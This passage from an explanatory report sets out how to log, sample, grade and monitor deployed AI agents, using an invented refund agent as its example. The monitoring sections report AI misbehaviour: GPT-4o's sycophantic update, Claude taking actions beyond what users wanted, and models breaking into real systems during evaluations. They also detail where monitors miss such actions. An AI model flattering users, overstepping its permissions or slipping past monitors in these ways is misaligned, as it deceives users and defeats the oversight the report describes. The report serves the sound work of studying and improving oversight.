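Reconciliation finds missing entries, but someone could still alter a trace after the check. A *hash chain* is a common way to make later changes visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. For three log entries, the chain works as follows:

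1. The logging software computes *h*₁ = H(entry 1), where H is the hash function, and stores *h*₁ beside the entry.
2. It joins *h*₁ to the second entry and computes *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ + entry 2).
3. It does the same for the third entry, so *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ + entry 3). Each fingerprint now depends on everything before it.
4. At the end of the day, the company sends *h*₃ to someone outside, such as its auditor or a public time-stamping service. This copy is a *checkpoint*.
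5. Later, the auditor computes all the fingerprints again from the entries and compares the last one with the checkpoint.

Suppose the second entry records an approval at 10:05, after a payment at 10:02, and a manager later changes the approval time to 10:01. The stored *h*₂ no longer matches the entry. The manager could recompute *h*₂ and *h*₃ to make the chain look consistent, but the new *h*₃ would differ from the auditor's copy. Without a checkpoint, nobody outside the company could detect the change. Even with daily checkpoints, the manager could rewrite the current day's entries before the company sends that day's checkpoint.

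*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an operator runs the log within its own systems, others still have to trust the operator. *Article 14 at runtime*, a forum post by the developer of a logging tool, describes hash chains as a simple way to reveal tampering without a trusted third party, but that claim is too strong if the company itself might tamper with the log.

A hash chain also can't reveal events that were never recorded in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Dai and colleagues gave a coding harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had changed the records after the harness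 wrote them.

False information can enter a trace even when the harness records events accurately. Code usually converts a tool's result into readable text before the model sees it, and *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines cases where this text misstates what the tool did. In a hypothetical case, a search tool returns a customer's first 20 orders without mentioning that there are more, and an agent then refuses a refund because it "found no order". The trace would accurately preserve the misleading text. To find such faults, the paper includes instructions for an AI model to compare each tool's text with what its code did.

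A second source can expose some of these errors. Dai and colleagues changed failed software test results to passes before they reached either the model or the log. The recorder on the model's side copied the false result, but the other recorder had the test program's exit code, which showed the failure in all 11 affected runs. For the invented retailer, the bank statement could similarly expose a refund that the payment system wrongly reported as paid.

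### What the law requires, and what the standards add

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article lists exact minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

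*Article 19* separately requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for deployers in paragraph 6. Both duties depend on who controls the logs. This may be unclear when a deployer's agent runs on a provider's servers, so the contract should specify who controls them.

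The invented refund agent is probably not high-risk, in which case none of these duties apply to it. Even so, keeping records for only six months would be a poor choice for the retailer if an auditor visits once a year, because about half the year's records could be gone. Zhao also notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could meet the logging duty and still be unable to show that a supervisor approved every large refund.

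Two unfinished standards should make the duty more specific. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical basis for AI system logging, while Europe's prEN 18229-1 connects that work to the AI Act. If a company follows a European standard adopted for this purpose, authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*.

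By September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, according to Zhao. The catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1*, CEN-CENELEC's draft of the European standard, shows that it went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If that date holds, companies with standalone high-risk systems will have about six months to use the standard before their duties begin in December 2027. The publication date may well slip. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

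### How much to record, and for how long

Recording everything puts customers' privacy at risk. A full refund trace may include a home address, a complaint about a medical product and the agent's speculation about whether the customer is lying. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that complete logs become valuable targets for attackers. Removing names gives only partial protection. Rao and colleagues cite research showing how time stamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user.

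Storage is probably a smaller problem than the time people spend matching records and investigating differences. The outside record that Dai and colleagues kept needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and took 2.78 times as much the way they stored it. In the replies to *Article 14 at runtime*, one commenter objects that examining every agent action would amount to permanent suspicion, and points out that regulators do not review every keystroke in a bank. The tool's developer answers that banks do score every transaction automatically, but send only a small fraction to people. It makes sense to divide the work the same way here, with software recording and reconciling every refund while people examine discrepancies, a random sample and any alarms that monitors raise from the traces.

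Infosecurity Magazine suggests matching the detail of the records to what the agent can do. An agent that summarises public documents needs far less detailed records than one that moves money. The invented retailer could keep the refund number, versions, amount, approval and result for every case until the annual audit is over. It could keep customers' messages and the agent's reasoning for a shorter time, and let only the people who investigate complaints see them.

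A hash chain can accommodate deletion if the retailer plans for it. The retailer stores each message separately and puts only a fingerprint in the chain, computed from the message and a secret random number. The random number prevents anyone from working out a short message by trying likely ones. The retailer can later delete the message and the random number without breaking the chain.

Deletion limits what the retailer can prove, because a second person may be unable to decide the case again without the customer's message. The retailer should therefore draw and check each month's random sample before deleting anything, and it has to pause deletion for cases under dispute. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules, which is reasonable for high-risk systems. For the refund agent, the retailer has to justify its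 own retention period under data protection law, and the chance of needing the records someday is a weak justification for keeping every customer's complaint.

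## Measuring reliability on live work

The invented retailer claims that at most 2% of its refund decisions each month breach policy. To check this, it has a second person decide a sample of cases again. The sample gives an estimate of the breach rate, but catching a single breach in time to stop it requires live monitors.

### How many cases to check

The sample has to be random. Software should pick the cases from the list of incoming requests rather than from the traces, because a request without a trace may be one that went wrong. Complaints are a good place to look for faults, but they can't be used to estimate the breach rate.

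Suppose that the agent's true breach rate is exactly 2%. Each randomly chosen decision then has a 98% chance of following the policy, and the chance that *n* decisions all follow it is 0.98^*n*. The retailer wants an agent this bad to pass at most 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here:

0.98^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

The retailer therefore needs 149 cases without a breach. A worse agent would be even less likely to pass. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a rough answer without logarithms (3/149 ≈ 2%).

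The trouble with this test is that it also fails good agents. An agent with a true rate of 1%, half the permitted rate, passes only 0.99^149 ≈ 22% of the time. A larger sample that tolerates a few breaches is fairer to it and just as strict with an agent at 2%:

| Breaches allowed | Cases to check | Chance that a 2% agent passes | Chance that a 1% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 5% | 22% |
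| 2 | 313 | 5% | 39% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 4% | 79% |

Distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 1,500 cases. At five minutes a case, that is 125 hours of work a month, compared with about 12 hours for 149 cases. The retailer can reasonably choose the smaller test, as long as it doesn't treat a failed test as proof of a bad agent. It should also publish the uncertainty with the result. One participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues held complained that people who monitor AI systems ignore uncertainty. "Two breaches in 313 cases, so probably below 2%" is much more informative than "99.4% accurate".

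Rare kinds of decision need their own sample. Only 1,000 of the hypothetical month's decisions are refusals, so a sample of 149 would contain about 15 of them. If the retailer samples refusals separately and finds that 15% break the policy, against 0.56% of other decisions, it can weight each rate by its share of all decisions to get the overall rate: 0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 0.56% ≈ 2.0%.

No sample can support a claim that allows zero breaches, such as the approval claim.

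### Average success and consistency

A breach rate is an average over many different requests, so it doesn't show whether the agent would decide the same request the same way twice. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and its attempts are independent. Its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8 ≈ 43%. Another agent that always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on a tenth also averages 90%, but it will succeed eight times in a row on any of the nine.

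*Pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one does. The first agent has a pass^8 of 43% and a pass@8 of almost 100%, so it matters a lot which one a vendor quotes. Pass@8 is close to irrelevant for a refund agent, because each customer usually gets one decision.

The hypothetical retailer would find the second agent easier to manage, because staff could take over the tenth kind of request. With the first agent, two customers with identical cases would get different results 18% of the time. The retailer can find out which kind of agent it has by rerunning a sample of past requests eight times each in a copy of the system that can't issue payments.

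*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency along with three other aspects of reliability. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, so it is useful only alongside a success rate. It is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The first agent above scores 0.64 and the second scores 1.

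The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, in which agents change bookings and pay refunds. They ran each task five times and computed twelve measures in all:

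| Aspect | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs | Outcomes often differed; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy fell after tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats; rewording still hurt some of them |
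| Predictability (3) | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate, whether it separated successes from failures, and a score combining both | Newer models matched their average success better; picking out the failures improved much less |
| Safety (2) | How often agents broke rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations were | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong refunds or charges were the most common violation |

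Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

The confidence results matter most for the invented retailer because an obvious safeguard, having the agent hand off any case it is unsure about, relies on that confidence. On τ-bench, most models' confidence after a task was about as useful as a random number for telling right answers from wrong ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

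Twenty-six airline tasks are a narrow basis for predicting how an agent will handle refunds, and the researchers tested only one arrangement of tools and instructions on each set of tasks. They also left safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide rare but severe failures. I think the measures are more useful than the scores, because a deployer can compute most of the twelve measures on its own cases.

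### When the right answer is disputed or late

Even published tests can contain errors. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks, the agents were markedly more accurate and looked less overconfident, since a wrong key makes an agent that is sure of a correct answer look overconfident.

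Live cases come with no answer key at all. At the invented retailer, two people should decide each sampled case from scratch, without seeing the agent's decision or each other's. Their raw rate of agreement will look impressive whatever they do, because breaches are rare. If each grader marked 2% of cases as breaches at random, they would still agree on about 96% of cases (0.98² + 0.02²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

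kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Graders who agree on 98% of cases would have a kappa of about 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Suppose the graders check 500 cases, agree on 6 breaches and disagree about 8 more. The breach rate in the sample is then between 1.2% and 2.8%, and grading more cases won't narrow that range, because the policy is unclear. Someone outside customer service should settle the 8 cases, since the head of customer service owns the claim. The retailer should report the range as well as the final figure, and then clarify the policy for future cases.

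Other answers arrive late. Rao and colleagues cite research on deployed systems in which the correct answers were often delayed, costly or unavailable. The invented agent might refund a returned coat in March, and the warehouse might open the box in April and find it empty. A grader can decide immediately whether the agent followed the policy, because that depends on what the agent could have known in March, but has to wait for the outcome to judge whether the customer was honest.

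The retailer should wait a set period, say 60 days, before scoring outcomes, and assign each error to the month of the decision. If it counts unresolved cases as correct, the latest month will tend to look best.

### Using a model as a grader

A language model could grade all 10,000 decisions overnight, but its grades would need checking too. Vadlamani and colleagues describe this general problem as "who audits the auditor?" Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to find rule violations, and they list its reliability among the limitations of their work.

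When breaches are rare, even a fairly good grader can produce a very inaccurate breach rate. Suppose 200 of the invented month's 10,000 decisions break the policy. The grader catches 80% of those breaches (160) and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions (294). It therefore flags 454 decisions, which gives an apparent breach rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 2%.

The retailer can do much better by using the model to sort cases before people grade them. In this example, people grade 300 of the 454 flagged decisions and 700 of the 9,546 that the model passed. They might find 106 breaches in the first group and 3 in the second. Scaling each group up to its full size gives

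454 × 106/300 + 9,546 × 3/700 ≈ 160 + 41 = 201 breaches,

or 2.0% of all decisions. People have graded 1,000 cases, but the estimate is about as precise as one from 2,800 cases drawn at random, because the sorting concentrates their effort where the breaches are.

The same grades can be used to compare the model's judgments with people's. The model caught about 160 of 201 breaches (80%) and flagged about 294 correct decisions (3%). The catch rate is less certain than the false-flag rate because it depends on just three breaches people found among the cases the model had passed. If they had found six, the estimated catch rate would have fallen to 66%. A retailer that asked people to check only the flagged cases would not learn about the breaches the model missed.

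People should grade before they see the model's verdict, or they will tend to agree with it. The retailer also has to repeat the calibration when the grader's model or instructions change. It has to do the same when the agent changes, because a new version may make kinds of mistakes that the grader has never had to catch. A grader from the same model family as the agent could misunderstand the policy in the same ways.

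### Watching the rate over time

A breach rate can change even when nobody has modified the agent, which is known as *drift*. Suppose the invented agent gets 5% of damage claims wrong and 1% of everything else. In a normal month, damage claims make up a quarter of requests, and the overall rate is 2%. After a storm they make up half, and the rate rises to 3%. The agent handles each kind of request as well as before, but the retailer has still broken its reliability claim, and it should probably move damage claims to staff until the backlog clears.

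To separate a change in the requests from a change in the agent, the retailer can compare breach rates within each kind of request. It should also have its graders regrade a few old cases each month to check whether they have become stricter, since that would raise the breach rate even if the agent hadn't changed.

Checking every month makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each monthly test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an agent that meets its claim. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%. Retesting the accumulated data after every few cases has a similar effect, and anyone who keeps doing this at the usual 5% threshold will eventually get a false alarm.

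Repeated sampling can also produce false passes. If a manager can keep drawing new samples of 149 until one contains no breaches, an agent with a 2% breach rate has an 18% chance of passing within four attempts. The retailer therefore has to fix the sample size and the number of permitted breaches before anyone sees a result.

*Sequential tests* let a checker look after every case without inflating false alarms. One version works like a bet against the claim that the rate is at most 2%:

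1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each randomly chosen case, multiply the score by 2 if the agent broke the policy (0.04/0.02) and by about 0.98 if it didn't (0.96/0.98). These factors compare a breach rate of 4% with one of 2%.
3. Raise the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair and the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair bets, guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the checker looks. If the true rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1 and a false alarm is even less likely.

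If the rate rises to 4%, the alarm will come after about 400 cases on average. A rise to 3% would take about 4,000, because the factors are set to detect a larger change. The retailer can choose smaller factors to catch smaller rises sooner. A long run of good cases pushes the score far below 1, so a later deterioration takes longer to detect. Restarting the score each month fixes this, but each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm.

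### Auditing as risk control

Vadlamani and colleagues propose organising all of this around risk. An auditor would write each desired property as a constraint, keep estimating the risk that the system violates it, and trigger an intervention when the risk passes an agreed limit. The findings would feed into the next version of the system, and the audit would count as a success if that version stayed within the limit.

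One of the methods they cite, *conformal risk control*, shows what an intervention could look like. The invented retailer wants the agent to make wrong decisions on its own in at most 2% of cases, and to pass uncertain cases to staff. It takes 500 recent graded cases and tries out different confidence thresholds, below which a case goes to a person. For each threshold it counts the errors *k* that the agent would still have made alone. It then picks the lowest threshold at which

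(*k* + 1) / (500 + 1) ≤ 0.02,

which allows at most 9 errors. If new cases resemble the 500, the expected error rate will be at most 2%.

That condition is the method's main weakness, because drift violates it. The method also depends on a useful confidence score. If the scores were as uninformative as those on τ-bench, the retailer would have to send a large share of cases to staff to remove a few errors. And the 2% is an average, so the errors could fall mostly on one group of customers. Vadlamani and colleagues present the method as a research programme and have not tested it on a deployed agent. Its main advantage is that it ties a measurement to an action decided in advance, which a monthly report alone does not do.

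*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. The Act calls this *post-market monitoring*. The law firm CMS explains that the data must cover a system's whole lifetime and let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

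The provider has to follow a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. The Commission is due to issue guidance on the plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty starts to apply to standalone high-risk systems. The article sets no sample size or error rate, so a provider will have to choose and justify its own. The duty probably doesn't cover the hypothetical refund agent.

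### Two failures that pre-release tests missed

In 2025, two of the largest AI laboratories published accounts of faults that had passed their tests and reached users. Both the faults and the reasons the tests missed them were very different.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

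Before release, OpenAI ran its standard test sets, had experts talk to the model, and gave the update to a small number of users. The test results looked good and the users liked the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

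A larger trial would not have helped, because it would still have measured what people liked, and people tend to like flattery. The invented retailer would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction, since an agent that waives return deadlines will get excellent ratings. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the only evidence is the testers' judgement.

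Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The first, which began on 5 August 2025, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, and sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word.

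Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The first bug would have been hard to see in an average error rate. If, for example, misrouting raised a request's chance of a wrong answer by 10 percentage points and affected 0.8% of requests, an overall error rate of 2% would have risen to 2.08%, and it would take roughly 190,000 graded cases to detect that reliably.

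Breaking the results down by server would have exposed the fault far sooner, since the error rate on the wrong servers would have been 12%. Averages also hide how unevenly such a fault can affect users. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on its live systems.

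Both accounts come from the companies at fault, and neither includes outside confirmation. They are still unusually useful, because the companies had little to gain from admitting that users noticed the problems before their tests detected them.

### Detecting a silently changed model

A deployer that uses a model over the internet can't see when the provider changes it. The version number in the trace helps somewhat, and a contract can require the provider to give notice of changes. But Anthropic's bugs changed the model's answers without changing its name, so the hypothetical retailer also needs to test the model's behaviour.

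A simple test for changes in an AI agent's behavior is to rerun a fixed set of requests. For example, a retailer could pick 50 past cases, remove the customers' details, and run each one 20 times in March and 20 times in April through the same connection that its live agent uses. Borderline cases are the most informative, since a case that any model would approve reveals almost nothing. If the agent approved a borderline case in 14 of 20 runs in March and 7 of 20 in April, something may have changed.

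Testing the 50 cases separately would produce two or three false alarms a month at the usual 5% level. A *permutation test* treats them as one:

1. For each case, take the difference between the March and April approval rates and square it. Add up the 50 results.
2. For each case, shuffle the 40 runs at random into a pretend March and a pretend April, and compute the total again.
3. Repeat the shuffling 1,000 times. If only 10 of the shuffled totals are as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

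Answers can also vary for harmless reasons. Rabanser and colleagues note that a model's output may change with the load on the provider's servers, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The retailer should spread its runs over different hours and days. It should also first compare two sets from the same month to see how much variation is normal.

Running the test on both the bare model and the complete agent is worthwhile because the two can change separately. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a decline in March and April 2026 caused by three changes to its products. The model service that other developers use was unaffected, so testing only the bare model would have missed the decline. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a break of more than an hour. The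 third was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed that it reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after release.

A fixed set of requests will miss rare faults. If a provider misroutes 0.8% of requests, about 8 of the retailer's 1,000 runs will be affected, too few for the test to detect. The test also can't show whether a change is for the worse. When it flags a change, the retailer should grade a fresh sample of live decisions and stop relying on last month's breach rate until it has the results. It should also grade a fresh sample after giving the agent new powers.

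## Monitoring what agents do as they do it

The invented retailer needs a *monitor* to catch an action while someone can still stop or reverse it, in addition to its monthly sample. A monitor is software, a model or a person that examines the agent's actions and raises alarms.

Monitors mostly look for *unauthorised actions*, which go beyond the powers an agent's owner has granted it and are rarer than mistaken refunds. Suppose the invented agent is allowed to edit order records to correct misspelt addresses, but it changes a delivery date so that a late return qualifies for a refund. A grader who checked the refund against the altered record would find nothing wrong.

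### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Example at the invented retailer | What it costs | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The payment system refuses any refund to a card other than the one that paid | Almost nothing per case, but someone has to write and update the rules | Limits that a program can check exactly |
| Statistical alarms | An alarm when a day's refunds far exceed the usual number | Little computing, plus staff time to work out what an alarm means | Sudden bursts, and patterns across many cases |
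| A model that reads traces | A second model judges whether each action was within the agent's powers | A model call for each action or case, plus the false alarms | Actions that are wrong only in context |
| Human spot checks | A supervisor reads 300 random traces a month | 25 hours, at five minutes a trace | Frequent faults, and faults that nobody thought to look for |

Fixed rules should come first wherever they are sufficient, provided they are built into the payment system and not just the agent's prompt. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer at NormCyber, gives similar advice in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. But fixed rules don't catch problems that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. For example, any rule that simply lets the agent edit orders would allow the changed delivery date.

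Monitoring can also prevent breaches before they happen. The rule checker that Alamdari and colleagues tested on agents' logs can run while the agent works. They add a predictor, which estimates the risk that the agent will break a rule later in the task, and an intervenor, which changes the agent's input or replaces its output to prevent the breach. In their experiments, agents monitored this way broke significantly fewer rules and did their tasks almost as well.

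Statistical alarms are easy to run but detect only large changes. The example agent pays about 300 refunds a day. If refunds arrived independently, the daily count would typically vary by about 17 (the square root of 300), so an alarm set at 350 would rarely go off by chance. It would catch a fault that caused 60 extra refunds in one day, but not 20 unauthorised refunds spread over a month.

A model that reads traces can catch those 20 if it has been told what the agent may do. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express. The retailer's monitor needs a written list of the agent's powers, stating that the agent may correct addresses but may not change dates. Without that list, the model applies its own standard of good behaviour.

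The retailer also has to decide what the monitor reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of the agent's tools, because those can contain hostile instructions. As a result, the monitor sometimes can't tell where the agent got a piece of information. That would be a serious gap at the retailer, where the delivery date matters to almost every decision, so its monitor should fetch the original date from the courier's records. Other monitors read the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary.

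### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

If a monitor checks actions before they run, every action has to wait, and a wrong verdict stops legitimate work. Reviewing actions afterwards avoids both problems but lets the harm happen. The choice should depend mainly on whether anyone can undo the action. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic justifies after-the-fact monitoring by saying that it can reverse many harmful actions, or that their impact is small compared with the value of catching them. The invented retailer can review edits to order records afterwards, because it can restore a record in seconds, but it should check refunds before they go out, because it may never recover one sent to a stranger's card.

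Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of blocking. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo. Most other actions go to a model that gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same evidence again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

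Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions. The quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

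After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue the task. The system calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. At the invented retailer, a block could pass the case to staff.

Asking a person to approve each action is the older way of blocking, and it seems to work badly when requests are frequent and mostly harmless. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so adding human approval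 would have raised its total only to 943. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, a deployer shouldn't count an approval step as a monitor until it has measured how often its own staff catch dangerous requests.

Checking each action separately can also miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found sequences in which each step could look acceptable but nobody would have approved the outcome. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to let the model continue. This suits long tasks because a false alarm delays the work without discarding it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced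 a further multistage monitor, which Constellation Research's *OpenAI* describes as running at every token (the fragments of text a model produces one at a time) and escalating concerns.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 20 of the invented retailer's 10,000 cases in a month contain an unauthorised action. Its monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- real alarms: 0.90 × 20 = 18
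- false alarms: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

Only 18 of the 118 alarms (15%) are real, even though the monitor gives the right verdict in 99% of cases. This is because unauthorised actions are rare (they have a low *base rate*). A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.8% of cases, so a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" is worthless here. The retailer needs to know the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

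The monitor is still useful. At five minutes an alarm, staff need about 10 hours to find 18 unauthorised actions, whereas reading all 10,000 cases would take more than 800 hours. A second stage can improve the ratio further. The table applies the rates from Anthropic's coding tests to the invented retailer, purely to illustrate the trade-off:

| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
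|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's monitor | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Anthropic's quick check alone | 19 | 848 | 2% |
| Anthropic's two stages | 17 | 40 | 29% |

If each missed action would cost the retailer thousands of euros, it might accept the 848 false alarms to catch two more. For ordinary refunds, the two-stage monitor is probably better.

The retailer's own monitor misses two unauthorised actions, which sit somewhere among the 9,882 cases it didn't flag. A natural way to look for them is to read a random sample of unflagged cases, say 300. The chance that the sample contains neither is about

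(1 − 300/9,882)² ≈ 94%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would have to read about 7,700 cases, which would take some 640 hours.

A far worse monitor could easily pass the same check. If it caught only 2 of the 20 unauthorised actions and missed 18, a sample of 300 unflagged cases would still contain none of the missed actions 57% of the time. When the sample contains none, probably no more than 1% of all unflagged cases (3/300) contain an unauthorised action. But 1% would be about 99 cases, so the sample is almost no help in determining whether the monitor catches 90% or 10% of unauthorised actions.

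### Does the monitor see everything?

Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that a dashboard and a system full of logs don't amount to visibility. "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this," he said of the company's recent incidents. He judges visibility by whether an organisation would catch such actions.

The first thing to measure is *coverage*, the share of the agent's actions that reach the monitor. The retailer can check it against the payment ledger, as it does with traces. If the monitor examined only 8,500 of the 8,953 refunds in the ledger, it cannot catch anything in the other 453, whatever its catch rate in tests.

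In April 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on how much of its internal AI use it monitors. For most internal users of the most common agent tools, one monitor read everything the model wrote when it used extended reasoning. A second monitor, which also read what the model had received, checked a random quarter of the steps in which those agents acted, plus everything the first monitor had flagged. If steps are sampled independently, the second monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of reading at least one step in a run with ten such steps, and a later step usually includes the earlier history. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the two monitors sampled only 5% and 0.2% respectively. Each monitor flagged about 1% of what it read. Other software then filtered and summarised the flagged material, and researchers read about 50 runs a week.

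Those figures left out an important area, evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company's monitoring work had missed them, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. After its models broke into real systems during evaluations, it built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

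A setting can also turn coverage off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use disabled the filters on platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to Anthropic's models. It also disabled logging, so no alarms reached a reviewer. These were chats rather than agents' actions, and a later review found no clearly concerning misuse. But the same failure could go unnoticed in any monitor, because one that has found nothing looks just like one that isn't running. The retailer can tell them apart by sending a harmless test case through every channel each day and checking that the alarm arrives.

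### How much does it catch?

Since random sampling can't measure the catch rate for rare actions, the retailer has to use cases whose answers it already knows. It can run past and staged incidents through a copy of the system that can't issue payments, then count the alarms. Fifty cases give only a rough figure. If the monitor catches 45 of them, its true catch rate on cases like these probably lies between 78% and 97%.

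The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. Anthropic's tests of auto mode found miss rates of 5.7% on artificial attempts to steal data, 7% on attacks designed by the research company Apollo Research, 11% on the dangerous commands in the tester study, and 17% on real cases of Claude overstepping. Anthropic improved the monitor between some of these tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the highest miss rate came from the real cases, so a deployer that hears only the 5.7% figure will expect too much of the monitor.

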